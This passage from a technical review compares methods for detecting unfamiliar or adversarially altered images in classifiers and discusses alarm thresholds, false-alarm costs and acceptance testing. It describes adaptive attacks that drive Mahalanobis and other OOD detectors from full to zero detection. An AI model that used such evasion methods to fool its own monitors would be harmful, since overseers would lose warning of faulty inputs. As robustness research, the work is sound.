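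The altered images still show known classes, so the study measures how well detectors catch attacks on familiar inputs and provides little evidence about disguised unfamiliar ones. It also did not include adversarially trained classifiers. The detectors' failures are informative because the attacks got past most of them without being designed to do so, but their successes against PGD are much weaker evidence of robustness. Lorenz and colleagues propose four levels of testing, with adaptive attacks at the top, though they do not regard resistance to such attacks as the ultimate goal for OOD detectors.

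A detector that combines several signals still needs an adaptive test. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) combines an energy score, an estimate of how close the prediction is to changing, and a check that the prediction stays stable when the image is flipped or cropped. Against ten attacks not designed to evade it, TriScore's average AUROC was 62% to 72% across four ImageNet networks, higher than that of 15 other detectors on each network. Gursoy and Mansard state that it is not robust to an attacker who takes it into account. Many images designed to fool TriScore also fooled MSP, GEN and the ordinary energy score, although the attack had not targeted those scores.

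An evaluation should also cover both false-alarm and evasion attacks. PRO, a detector that slightly changes each image to lower its score before judging it, reached an AUROC of 56.0% with GEN under the false-alarm attacks of Stoica and colleagues at 8/255, but only 10.5% under evasion attacks. Stoica and colleagues' own method, ROSS, adds random noise to the image 25 times and uses the median and spread of the resulting scores. With fDBD, it reached about 59% under both types of attack. The attacks in those tests followed the gradient of the underlying score, not the final ROSS score, so an attack tailored to ROSS might do more damage.

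### Mahalanobis distance against an informed attacker

The adaptive attack in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) heavily altered correctly classified CIFAR-10 images while keeping the classifier's original label. The classifier's confidence stayed close to 100%. In a small pilot, five people recognized 85% of the original images but only 8% of the most heavily altered ones.

On a standard ResNet-18, MSP and energy monitors flagged none of these images. The Mahalanobis detector flagged all of them at a threshold that rejected 5% of clean images. Borji then changed the attack so that it also kept the image's features close to those of the training classes. Mahalanobis detection fell from 100% to 0%. The attack still succeeded on at least 99% of the images, and the changes to the images were just as large.

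The attacker did not need the detector's exact settings. A second Mahalanobis detector, fitted to different images, also flagged none of the adapted images. Neither did a version with a separate covariance matrix for each class, once its threshold was set properly. That version had seemed to resist the attack at first, but Borji had set its threshold on the images used to fit it, and it rejected 77% of new clean images. A KNN detector had missed even the images from the original attack.

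Adversarial training did not prevent this evasion. Borji repeated the attack on an adversarially trained ResNet-18 that kept 45% accuracy under PGD. Mahalanobis detection again fell from 100% to 0%, and every attack succeeded. The attack took more effort only when the attacker put much more weight than necessary on fooling the detector.

These attacks allow far larger changes than the others in this section. The changes had a Euclidean length of about 12, nearly seven times the maximum under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The attacks represent an attacker who does not need the image to look normal and do not show how easily small changes would evade the same detector. Song and colleagues provide some evidence on small changes. On their adversarially trained network, the Mahalanobis detector accepted 63.5% of unmodified VOC12 photographs and 86.8% of altered ones.

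## Training the classifier to be uncertain on outliers

Confidence becomes a better sign of unfamiliar inputs if training includes outliers (examples from outside the familiar classes) and penalises confident predictions on them. On CIFAR-10, this can restore a robust network's ability to detect outliers in unmodified images to about the level of a standard network. Protecting against attackers also requires perturbing the outliers during training, and even then the protection is partial and much weaker on harder datasets.

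### From outlier exposure to attacked outliers

Outlier exposure adds one term to the standard loss. Let L(x, y) be the cross-entropy loss on a familiar input x with label y, and let x′ be a training outlier. No class is correct for an outlier, so its target is the uniform distribution u, which gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K. The loss on an outlier is:

L(x′, u) = −(1/K) Σₖ ln pₖ(x′) = ln Σₖ exp(zₖ) − z̄

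Here z̄ is the mean logit. The loss reaches its minimum, ln K, when all the logits are equal. Training minimises the average of L(x, y) over familiar inputs plus λ times the average of L(x′, u) over outliers.

With three classes, the minimum loss is 1.10. An outlier with the airplane's logits, (4, 1, 0), has a loss of 2.40, so training would strongly correct it. The apple's logits, (1.5, 1, 0.8), give a loss of only 1.14, which leaves little to correct. The evasion attack described earlier changed the apple's logits to (3, 1, 0.5), which give a loss of 1.70, but outlier exposure does not train on the altered apple.

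During training, ACET, which Hein and colleagues proposed alongside their theorem on ReLU networks, searches for the perturbation of each outlier that makes the classifier most confident and penalises that confidence. ALOE also perturbs the in-distribution inputs, so it combines ordinary adversarial training with training on attacked outliers. The table shows the two terms of each objective, with every maximum taken over perturbations δ within the budget.

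| Method | Familiar inputs | Outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | L(x, y) | None |
| Adversarial training | max L(x + δ, y) | None |
| Outlier exposure | L(x, y) | L(x′, u) |
| ACET | L(x, y) | max L(x′ + δ, u) |
| ALOE, RATIO | max L(x + δ, y) | max L(x′ + δ, u) |

Augustin and colleagues introduced RATIO, which has the same objective as ALOE but uses an ℓ2 budget instead of an ℓ∞ one. Their measurements also showed that plain adversarial training weakens detection.

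Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested three of the possible combinations on CIFAR-10, including one that is missing from the table, which perturbs the familiar images but not the outliers. The outliers were photographs of food. These are the AUROC values for MSP at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, averaged over eight sets of unfamiliar images:

| Training | No attack | Familiar altered | Unfamiliar altered | Both altered |
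|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 73.5% | 46.2% | 44.2% | 17.4% |
| With unperturbed outliers | 78.0% | 54.4% | 52.7% | 28.5% |
| With perturbed outliers (ALOE) | 84.3% | 66.4% | 53.8% | 28.7% |

Adding unperturbed outliers to training improved every score. Perturbing the outliers as well simulates an attack on unfamiliar images, but it barely helped against that attack and helped most when the attacker altered familiar images. Other differences between the training recipes may explain part of this pattern. Even so, adding a worst-case term to the loss does not guarantee protection against the corresponding attack.

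### A certified limit on confidence

The maximum confidence over perturbations of an outlier is hard to compute, and PGD may miss it. Instead of searching for it, Bitterwolf and colleagues (2020) calculated an upper bound on the confidence within an ℓ∞ ball around the outlier and trained the network to lower that bound.

The calculation, called interval bound propagation, starts from the range of values that each pixel can take. From these ranges it computes the range of every activation in the first layer, then in the second, and so on up to the logits. Suppose it shows that the logit of class k can exceed that of class j by at most gₖⱼ. The probability of class k then satisfies:

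pₖ ≤ 1 / (1 + Σⱼ≠ₖ exp(−gₖⱼ))

The largest of these limits over all classes is also a limit on the MSP. For example, if the airplane logit can exceed the bird and truck logits by at most 1.2 and 1.5, the apple's probability of being an airplane cannot exceed 0.66. If the alarm threshold is 0.60, a perturbed apple might still evade the monitor. If training reduces the two gaps to 0.6 and 0.7, the limit falls to 0.49. If the limits for the other two classes are also below 0.60, no perturbation within the budget can make this apple evade the monitor.

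The true maximum confidence lies between the highest value an attack finds and the certified upper bound. That bound may be far too high, because the calculation treats activations as if they could all reach their extremes at once.

Each guarantee covers one image and one perturbation budget, and does not extend to larger perturbations or other changes, such as rotations. An engineer can compute the limit for any image, but training lowers it only on the training outliers, so for a new kind of outlier it could be close to 1 and therefore useless. The guarantee also does not prevent false alarms or attacks that change the class of a familiar image, because the certified term applies only to outliers. One advantage of leaving familiar images unperturbed is that accuracy falls little, as Bitterwolf and colleagues reported.

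### Separate detectors on robust features

Azizmalayeri and colleagues' method, ATD, detects outliers with a small second network, the discriminator, instead of the classifier's confidence. The discriminator learns to separate familiar features from unfamiliar ones, using features from a network trained with HAT, the form of adversarial training designed to lose less accuracy.

The unfamiliar features come from food photographs and from a generator, which learns to produce features that the discriminator misclassifies as familiar. Training perturbs the familiar images and the food photographs but not the generated features, which are already designed to be misclassified.

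The team attacked ATD with 100 steps of PGD at 8/255, aimed at the detector. On CIFAR-10, the average AUROC was 94.3% without an attack, 86.2% when only the out-of-distribution images were attacked, and 69.3% when the in-distribution images were attacked too. On CIFAR-100, the values were 87.7%, 73.9% and 55.3%. Robust features were essential, since the CIFAR-10 values fell to 70.6%, 14.7% and 2.9% with features from a standard network.

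ATD scored much lower in two later tests on a harder pair of datasets, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar dataset and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar one. When both were altered at 8/255, ATD's AUROC fell from 80.1% to 35.0% in *HALO* and from 82.0% to 37.1% in Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*. The close agreement between the two tests suggests that ATD's higher original average came partly from easier test sets, such as handwritten digits.

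Mirzaei and Mathis proposed AROS, which needs no outlier images. They first train a classifier adversarially, then fit a normal distribution to the features of each class. Samples from the unlikely regions of these distributions serve as fake outliers. A neural differential equation then processes both real and fake features, and a final layer separates the two. The monitor's score is the probability that this layer assigns to "unfamiliar".

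The differential equation should cancel out small disturbances. For example, dz/dt = z − z³ has stable equilibria at 1 and −1. Suppose outliers settle at 1 and familiar inputs at −1. If an attacker moves an outlier's starting value from 0.8 to 0.5, z still ends up near 1, but if the attacker moves it to −0.1, z goes to −1 and the outlier is treated as familiar. Stability therefore protects against small disturbances in the features, but the encoder must keep small changes to the image from causing large changes in the features.

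With 1,000 PGD steps and both kinds of image altered, AROS gave these AUROC values:

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Budget | No attack | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 88.2% | 80.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 74.3% | 67.0% |
| ImageNet-1K | Average of five sets | 4/255 | 79.8% | 70.6% |

These losses are very small for attacks on both kinds of image. On the CIFAR-10 test, the stability terms in the loss mattered most, and without them the attacked AUROC was 17.6%. It was 56.7% when the first classifier had standard instead of adversarial training, and 67.3% when an ordinary final layer replaced the orthogonal one, which is meant to keep the two groups further apart. The choice of fake outliers mattered much less, since replacing them with random noise in feature space lowered the score only to 76.5%.

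Stabilising the network's response had such a strong effect that researchers should check whether the defence simply hides useful gradients from the attack. The AUROC was still 78.9% under AutoAttack, which is reassuring because one of AutoAttack's four parts uses no gradients. A retest by another team would be stronger evidence.

### HALO: separate terms for accuracy and stability

HALO returns to a single classifier and reads the alarm from its output probabilities. Its loss uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p, q), which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are equal. In the notation above, its two terms are:

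- **Familiar inputs:** L(x, y) + β · max KL(p(x), p(x + δ)) + γ · L(x̃, ỹ)
- **Outliers:** KL(p(x′), u) + β · max KL(p(x′), p(x′ + δ))

ALOE trains only on the perturbed version of each input. HALO trains the classifier to give the right output on the unperturbed input and penalises any change in that output under attack, as TRADES does for in-distribution inputs. For outliers, minimising KL(p, u), the divergence between the classifier's output p and the uniform distribution u, raises the entropy of the output.

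The last term for familiar inputs comes from HAT. This term moves the image twice as far as the attack did, to x̃ = x + 2δ, and uses the label ỹ that a standard network gives to x + δ. This discourages the network from keeping the same prediction under changes much larger than the attack budget, because doing so would lower its accuracy.

*HALO* compares several methods on CIFAR-10 under a 40-step PGD attack on each method's detection score, with a budget of 8/255. The outlier training set was TIN597, which consists of everyday photographs. The table averages the published AUROC values over six sets of unfamiliar images. One of the methods, ATOM, adds a class for outliers and trains on perturbed outliers but unperturbed familiar images.

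| Method | No attack | False-alarm attack | Evasion attack | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 96.6% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| ATOM | 96.7% | 9.5% | 64.6% | 0.5% |
| TRADES (no outliers) | 72.0% | 57.6% | 60.5% | 46.1% |
| ALOE | 76.5% | 53.1% | 59.0% | 35.9% |
| ATD | 88.0% | 66.1% | 72.3% | 48.9% |
| HALO | 91.1% | 77.8% | 79.6% | 61.8% |

Outlier exposure alone works very well until the images are attacked, when it becomes useless. ATOM resists evasion but not false alarms, as expected, because it leaves familiar images unperturbed. ALOE does slightly worse than TRADES under every attack, even though it trains on attacked outliers and TRADES uses no outliers. ATD's average depends heavily on handwritten digits. Without them, its AUROC when both familiar images and outliers are altered falls to 39.6%, below the 48.6% of TRADES.

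HALO has the best average results in all three attack settings, but its average FPR95 under evasion attacks was still 54.6%. Depending on how FPR95 is defined, a monitor with its threshold set for a 95% true positive rate would misjudge more than half of either the familiar or the unfamiliar images under these attacks.

HALO's robustness does not appear to come from hidden gradients. With CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar set, its MSP had an AUROC of 67.9% under a direct evasion attack, 78.3% on images altered to attack ATD, and 78.4% under a gradient-free attack. If hidden gradients had caused the robustness, the last two attacks would probably have lowered the AUROC more than the direct one did.

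A separate set of runs isolates the effect of the outliers. In the table below, the first two networks have the same weight β on stability, and the second adds only the outlier terms. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, evasion | AUROC, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 80.6% | 48.0% | 71.9% | 60.8% | 46.3% |
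| HALO without the HAT term | 83.4% | 47.1% | 90.2% | 77.9% | 58.8% |
| Full HALO | 84.2% | 47.6% | 92.0% | 80.2% | 60.4% |

The outlier terms raised the AUROC by 18 points without an attack and by 17 points under evasion, while robust accuracy fell by less than one point. The full version, which uses a lower β and the HAT term, adds about two more points.

After HALO training, plain MSP had an average AUROC of 89.9% on unmodified images, close to the 91.1% of GEN, an entropy-based score. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, MSP averages about 90% over the same six test sets, based on the near- and far-OOD figures reported by Zhang and colleagues. HALO training therefore restored the confidence monitor to the level of a standard network on unmodified images.

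Relative Mahalanobis distance did worse on the same network, at 83.2%. Its results under attack may also be too favourable, because the attack targeted the output probabilities and not the distance. Replacing MSP with a feature-based detector therefore does not always improve detection, since the best detection score depends on which of the network's outputs or features training made informative.

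The gains are much smaller on harder datasets. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar dataset, HALO's average AUROC was 77.2% without an attack, compared with 69.5% for TRADES. HALO's average fell to 52.0% under evasion attacks. When attacks altered both kinds of image, it was 30.1%, about the same as TRADES at 30.0%. On Tiny ImageNet, HALO's AUROC under evasion attacks was about 52% even at a budget of 2/255.

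The number of classes explains only part of this difficulty. Training on just 25 of the CIFAR-100 classes raised the average AUROC under evasion from 52.3% to 57.5%. HALO separated German traffic signs from pictures of textures with an AUROC of 99.8% without an attack and 94.3% when an attack altered both. Someone deploying a classifier on a narrow, uniform set of familiar images may therefore get far better protection than the CIFAR-100 results suggest, at least against obviously different inputs.

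### Training without collected outliers

Collecting outliers takes work because each one must fall outside the familiar classes. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure* (2025), Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier instead used about 10,000 pictures from an image generator trained only on the familiar data. They sampled the generator more widely than usual, so that the pictures no longer looked like the familiar classes.

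Their method perturbs each generated picture in one step that lowers its energy, making it look more typical to the network:

x̂ = x′ − ε · sign(∇ₓE(x′))

Training then pushes the prediction on x̂ towards a uniform distribution. In the earlier table's terms, this is ACET with a one-step attack on the energy. Familiar images are left unperturbed because perturbing them made performance significantly worse.

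These are the AUROC values on unmodified images, averaged over eight sets of unfamiliar inputs. In the third row, random noise replaces the targeted perturbation.

| Training | CIFAR-10, MSP | CIFAR-10, energy | CIFAR-100, MSP | CIFAR-100, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.4% | 86.9% | 79.2% | 81.8% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.4% | 93.8% | 81.7% | 84.4% |
| Outlier exposure with noise | 94.7% | 96.6% | 84.5% | 91.1% |
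| Adversarial outlier exposure | 95.1% | 96.8% | 86.1% | 93.7% |

Generated outliers clearly help, and so does perturbing them. Random noise gives most of the improvement in the energy score, so the adversarial direction contributes less than the noise does. Training with PGD, a stronger attack, gave consistently worse results than training with the single-step attack.

The evidence on robustness is limited. Botschen and colleagues attacked only the unfamiliar images, using a single step that raised softmax confidence, although the monitor used the energy score. The AUROC declined slowly and stayed above 50%, but an iterative attack on the energy score could lower it further. Botschen and colleagues do not state the scale of the pixel values, so their perturbation budgets cannot be compared with 8/255.

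Li and colleagues' sharpness-aware geometric defence trains on perturbed familiar images, without outliers. It arranges their features on a sphere and in a hyperbolic space, keeping the classes compact and well separated. It also favours network weights that can change slightly with hardly any effect on the loss. At run time, the monitor measures the distance to the k-th nearest training image, as KNN does.

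On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 95.8% on unmodified images, compared with 94.2% for ATD, and ranged from 93.0% to 95.8% over five attacks at 8/255. These were standard attacks designed to change the predicted class, so the scores are little evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who targets the feature distance. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC was higher under PGD (88.1%) than without any attack (87.3%), which would be very unlikely if the attack had been effective against the monitor.

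On unmodified images, the complete method scored only 0.3 points below the same architecture without adversarial training or the sharpness step, which reached 96.1%. This may be partly due to its training attack, Jitter, which is designed to keep perturbations small once they have changed the prediction. When Li and colleagues replaced Jitter with PGD, the AUROC on unmodified images fell to 60.3%. The sharpness step contributed much less. Removing it lowered the average AUROC across all conditions from 94.8% to 94.5%, although the average FPR95 rose from 27.7% to 32.4%.

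### Whether detection carries over to new outliers

No training set can include every kind of unfamiliar input, so the gains need to extend to kinds of outliers not used in training. The six test sets in *HALO* partly test whether they do. The table compares TRADES, which uses no outliers, with HALO, which trained on everyday photographs as outliers. All values are AUROCs measured without an attack.

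| Unfamiliar images | Familiar: CIFAR-10 | Familiar: CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| The other CIFAR dataset | 71.7% → 83.4% | 65.3% → 68.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 77.0% → 90.7% | 68.9% → 80.7% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.1% → 94.6% | 68.9% → 81.5% |
| Textures | 73.7% → 96.1% | 59.4% → 79.9% |
| Scenes (Places365) | 78.1% → 89.7% | 68.8% → 77.9% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 51.6% → 92.3% | Not included |

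The largest gains are on digits and textures, which look quite different from the training outliers, rather than on Tiny ImageNet, which resembles them most. Detection therefore carried over well to far-OOD inputs. It carried over worst from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, where the unfamiliar classes resemble the familiar ones and the network seems to have learned little about the difference from everyday photographs.

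The contrast is sharper for plain outlier exposure, which reached 99.98% on Tiny ImageNet but only 73.6% on CIFAR-10 when CIFAR-100 was the familiar dataset. A deployer who tested it only on images like the training outliers would greatly overestimate how well it detects other outliers. Far-OOD inputs can also remain a problem. Song and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network with outlier exposure accepted nearly all random noise.

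Wide safety margins around the training outliers may help the classifier detect new ones. Adding a HAT-style term for outliers to HALO, which narrows those margins, lowered the AUROC from 80.2% to 76.4% under evasion and from 60.4% to 51.1% when both in-distribution and outlier images were altered. The HALO paper suggests that the term limits how far the network generalises from training outliers to different ones.

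### Costs in accuracy and training time

Most of the accuracy loss comes from perturbing familiar images. Adversarial outlier exposure, which does not perturb them, lowered accuracy from 94.6% to 94.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.5% to 74.8% on CIFAR-100. It offers no comparable defence against attacks that change the predicted class of a familiar image. HALO defends against those attacks too, but its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 84.2%, about ten points lower.

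ATD and AROS add a detector to features from an adversarially trained classifier, so a deployer can keep that classifier's predictions. Any loss of accuracy then comes from the adversarial training. In *HALO*'s tests, HAT, the training method behind ATD's features, had a clean accuracy of 83.6% and a robust accuracy of 47.6%. Li and colleagues do not report classification accuracy, so readers cannot judge how much their method reduces it.

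Attacks also dominate the training time. Standard training needs one forward and one backward pass per image, and a ten-step PGD attack adds ten more of each. Attacking an equal number of outliers doubles the total again, to about 22 times the work of standard training on the familiar images alone. The methods differ widely in how much training they need:

| Method | Training schedule |
|---|---|
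| Adversarial outlier exposure | 10 epochs of fine-tuning, with one-step attacks on outliers |
| HALO | 50 epochs, with ten-step attacks on familiar images and outliers |
| ATD | 20 epochs for the detector, after training the HAT network |
| AROS | 200 epochs of adversarial training, then 100 for the added layers |
| Sharpness-aware geometric defence | 500 epochs, with attacks on familiar images |

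An epoch is one pass through the training data, and the computation it requires depends on the network. HALO took about 75 minutes to train a ResNet-18 on one Nvidia H100 processor, plus the time to train the standard network that supplies labels for its HAT term. A version with extra training data took about 23 hours. AROS uses a much larger Wide ResNet, so each epoch requires far more computation. Adversarial outlier exposure requires the least computation to try on an existing classifier, and most of its improvement came in the first three epochs.

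## Setting and testing the alarm threshold after retraining

An alarm threshold chosen for a standard classifier usually causes many more false alarms after adversarial training, because the retrained classifier gives familiar inputs lower confidence scores. Refitting the threshold brings the false-alarm rate back to its target, but the monitor may then accept many more unfamiliar inputs than before. A team therefore needs to refit the threshold and then test the retrained classifier and its monitor together.

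### Keeping the old threshold

This example reuses the invented scores from the earlier illustration of smaller logit gaps, where adversarial training halved either every score or only the two groups' averages. With the standard classifier, a threshold of 2.36 accepts 95% of familiar inputs. The table compares keeping that threshold after adversarial training with refitting it.

| Classifier | Threshold | False alarms on familiar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs accepted |
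|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.36 | 5% | 36% |
| Every score halved | 2.36 (old) | 76% | 0.3% |
| Every score halved | 1.18 (refitted) | 5% | 36% |
| Averages halved, same spread | 2.36 (old) | 64% | 9% |
| Averages halved, same spread | 0.36 (refitted) | 5% | 74% |

If the old threshold is kept after retraining, false alarms rise from 5% to 76%, even when the ranking of inputs by confidence has not changed. The monitor also accepts almost no unfamiliar inputs, so a team that tested it only on those would think it had improved. Refitting the threshold fully repairs the monitor if every score has halved, but it restores only the false-alarm rate if the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap more than before.

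Operators will quickly notice frequent false alarms, but nothing alerts them when the detector misses an unfamiliar input. In the survey by Abdelkader and colleagues, 19 of the 30 practitioners relied on user feedback to find out that a model was not working properly, and 16 used monitoring tools. A team that relies on user feedback could respond to complaints about false alarms by lowering the threshold without checking what else the detector now lets through.

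### Refitting on the right data

An engineer should set the threshold last, since refitting the temperature also changes every MSP. With 1,000 held-out familiar images, a threshold meant to reject 5% will usually reject between 3.6% and 6.4% of new ones. Very small samples are useless. Even if an engineer sets the threshold just below the lowest of five scores, the expected false-alarm rate on new familiar inputs is one in six.

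*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), which studies monitors for robots that follow spoken or written instructions, gives no false-alarm rate for real robots because its five calibration runs on them were too few to set a 10% threshold. In simulation, an earlier monitor with a fixed alarm band had false-alarm rates from 8.2% to 23.2%, depending on the set of tasks. A monitor that kept updating its threshold had rates from 8.2% to 8.9%, but these rose to 19–37% when several conditions changed at once.

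Updating the threshold worked only when the updates used successful runs. When the monitor updated its threshold after every run, its false-alarm rate fell to 0.5%, but it flagged only 29% of failures instead of 94%. The same could happen to a confidence monitor if an engineer refits its threshold on live traffic. Low scores from unfamiliar inputs would pull the threshold down, and the monitor would accept more of those inputs.

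The familiar images must also resemble those the system will receive. *ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for software agents that schedule machine maintenance, kept its false-alarm rate between 2.1% and 3.4%, below the 5% limit, when the calibration machines and the deployed ones came from the same population. One rejected reading could trigger a run of others, so calibration had to use whole sequences of readings.

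If a camera monitor wrongly rejects 5% of frames, independently at random, then at ten frames per second it will raise at least one false alarm in about 40% of one-second periods. Errors in neighbouring frames are usually related, so the real figure will differ, and a team has to measure it on video.

Scores can drift again after release, and drift detectors raise false alarms. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) tested several detectors for 30 days on data that did not change. With fewer than 200 samples a day, the population stability index, a common measure of drift, raised an alarm nearly every day. At 200 samples, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two whole distributions, gave the best balance between false alarms and sensitivity.

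### When only 1% of inputs are unfamiliar

Suppose a system receives 100,000 inputs, of which 99,000 are familiar and 1,000 unfamiliar. Its threshold accepts 95% of the familiar ones, so it raises 4,950 false alarms whichever classifier it uses. The number of unfamiliar inputs it catches depends on the FPR95. The average values reported earlier for the standard ResNet-50 and the one trained at 8/255 give these results:

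| | Standard | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| FPR95 | 42.05% | 73.24% |
| Unfamiliar inputs caught | 580 | 268 |
| Unfamiliar inputs missed | 420 | 732 |
| False alarms | 4,950 | 4,950 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 10.5% | 5.1% |

About one in ten alarms would come from an unfamiliar input with the standard classifier, compared with about one in twenty with the robust one. The total number of alarms falls slightly, so a dashboard that only counts alarms would not show that a smaller share of them come from unfamiliar inputs.

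This calculation treats FPR95 as the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted, but the two values probably follow OpenOOD's reversed definition. In that case, the threshold flags 950 unfamiliar inputs with either classifier, while false alarms rise from about 41,600 to 72,500. The share of alarms that are correct then falls from 2.2% to 1.3%. The monitor becomes much less useful under either definition.

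AUROC does not reveal this problem because it does not depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are. *Trust Your Generator* (2024) notes that AUROC may be unsuitable when the numbers of familiar and unfamiliar inputs differ greatly. If 10% of inputs were unfamiliar, then at the FPR95 values above, 56% of alarms would be correct with the standard classifier and 37% with the robust one. A team should therefore estimate how often unfamiliar inputs occur before deciding whether a monitor is good enough.

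### How many false alarms a system can afford

Setting the threshold to accept 95% of familiar inputs is only a convention. *KAISEN* (2026), which tests monitors for clinical risk models, recommends no default threshold. One setting detected 40 of 48 artificial shifts in the data, with an average delay of about 3,000 patients, and raised 27 false alarms. A stricter setting raised no false alarms in one group of patients, but stricter settings can leave a degraded model in use for longer. The right choice depends on how much harm a delay would cause and how much work it takes to review false alarms.

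Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, turned this trade-off into a formula for robots that can stop and restart a task. Let p be the share of attempts that fail and d the share of failures the monitor catches. The monitor is worth using only if its false-alarm rate is below

f* = p/(1 − p) · d · (saving per caught failure) / (extra cost per false alarm)

Suppose 10% of attempts fail, the monitor catches all of them, each catch saves 0.3 times the cost of a reset, and each false alarm adds 1.2 times that cost. The monitor breaks even at a false-alarm rate of 0.1/0.9 × 0.3/1.2, or 2.8%. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found similar limits in simulation. Even an ideal detector that spotted every failure immediately broke even at a false-alarm rate of only 2.0% to 3.3%, and a real monitor tuned to a 5% false-alarm rate cost more than never intervening. Ordinary measures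 of detection and timing favoured the real monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons, but cost favoured them in none of 15.

Those limits reflect the small loss from each failure, since a failed attempt in the simulator only wasted time. For the 100,000 inputs above, the same formula shows that a 5% false-alarm rate is justified only if catching an unfamiliar input prevents at least 8.5 times the loss caused by a false alarm with the standard classifier, and 18.5 times with the robust one. A monitor that guards against crashes could easily meet that condition, while one that sends odd photographs to a human reviewer might not.

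### Choosing a detector for the retrained network

In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl and colleagues say that the top methods on established benchmarks are usually reliable for networks with standard training. For networks with advanced training or strong regularisation, they recommend detectors that do not rely on particular activation patterns, such as KNN, GRAM and relative Mahalanobis distance. They advise teams that want to use another detector to evaluate the options on their own network first, and they warn against using accuracy as a guide.

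This is a sensible starting point for a robust network, but even the recommended detectors need testing on it. Relative Mahalanobis distance did worse than MSP after HALO training, and GRAM cannot flag the classifier's own errors. A reasonable shortlist would include one or two of the recommended methods and MSP, which takes little compute and does flag errors.

### Acceptance tests

*Trust Your Generator* found no industry norm that prescribes a method for detecting inputs a model cannot handle, so a team has to set its own conditions for release.

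The tests should use the exact model that will ship, with its final weights, temperature, image processing and threshold. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) warn in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* that a monitor's results with one model do not guarantee similar results with another. An adversarially trained network counts as another model, even if its architecture is unchanged. The test images must also be separate from those used to fit the detector or set its threshold, since reusing them can overstate the detector's performance.

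The unfamiliar inputs should include near, far and extreme OOD images as well as sensor failures, with a separate result for each set. An average can hide a complete failure on one kind of input, and robust networks may lose the ability to reject even obviously unfamiliar images. With 1,000 images per set, a measured rate near 50% is accurate to about three percentage points.

The runway-detection experiment in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* shows why sensor failures need their own test. Under heavy image noise, the model made errors on 82% of images, and a monitor based on its internal activations caught only 6% of those errors. A second monitor that checked simple image properties, such as brightness and saturation, rejected every image. But it also rejected nearly every image under light noise, when the model was still correct on 68% of them.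 The test set should therefore include mild faults that the classifier can handle, to reveal needless alarms.

A team should also evaluate the detector separately on familiar inputs that the classifier labels correctly and those it labels wrongly. The overall false-alarm rate combines useful alarms on misclassified inputs with unhelpful alarms on correctly classified ones. Separate results also show whether the detector is finding unfamiliar inputs or mostly reacting to the classifier's mistakes.

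If the system may face attackers, the tests should include adaptive attacks on the monitor's score, both to evade detection and to trigger false alarms.

Finally, the team should report classification and rejection together. In the example of 100,000 inputs, the robust classifier's monitor misses 312 more unfamiliar inputs than the standard one's. But the standard ResNet-50 has an accuracy of 76.2% and the robust one 54.6%, so they misclassify about 23,600 and 45,000 of the familiar inputs, respectively. Even if all 4,950 alarms on familiar inputs were for misclassified ones, about 18,600 wrong answers would go unflagged with the standard classifier and 40,000 with the robust one. Unless mistakes on unfamiliar inputs are much more harmful than mistakes on familiar ones, the loss of accuracy matters more here than the loss of detection.

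### Measuring the benefit to the whole system

Guerin and colleagues propose three measures that capture both kinds of mistake. For a classifier, each is a share of all test inputs:

- **Safety gain:** wrong answers that the monitor rejects.
- **Residual hazard:** wrong answers that it accepts.
- **Availability cost:** right answers that it rejects.

The first two measures add up to the classifier's error rate. A team can also apply the measures to a whole system by counting accidents and lost operating time instead of wrong and rejected answers. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes how to do this in a simulator. Engineers run the same scenarios with and without the monitor, then count the dangerous events it prevented and its unnecessary interventions.

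Results for the whole system can be much worse than results for single images. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car that brakes for pedestrians, with a monitor that stops the car when it detects an anomaly. They ran 53 drives with different image faults.

| Measured by | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

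The monitor caught three-quarters of the errors on single images and rarely raised a false alarm. In the simulated drives, however, it prevented only half the accidents and cut driving time by 80%. One false alarm was enough to end a drive, so even a low false-alarm rate per image ended most drives early.

False alarms can also make a system less safe. In a second experiment, a monitor checked possible emergency landing sites for a drone. It looked effective when judged site by site, but rejecting a good site could leave the drone with no other safe option. *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (2022) likewise found that some monitors that scored well individually added little to the safety of the landing.

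More monitors catch more errors but also reject more correct results. In the runway experiment, the model made errors on 20.2% of ordinary test images. Three monitors, which checked the aircraft's position, the image properties and the model's activations, together caught about half of those errors. They also rejected correct results on 31.1% of all images, or about two in every five correct results. According to the study, the availability of such systems is still insufficient for safety-critical use.

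### A case study in pedestrian braking

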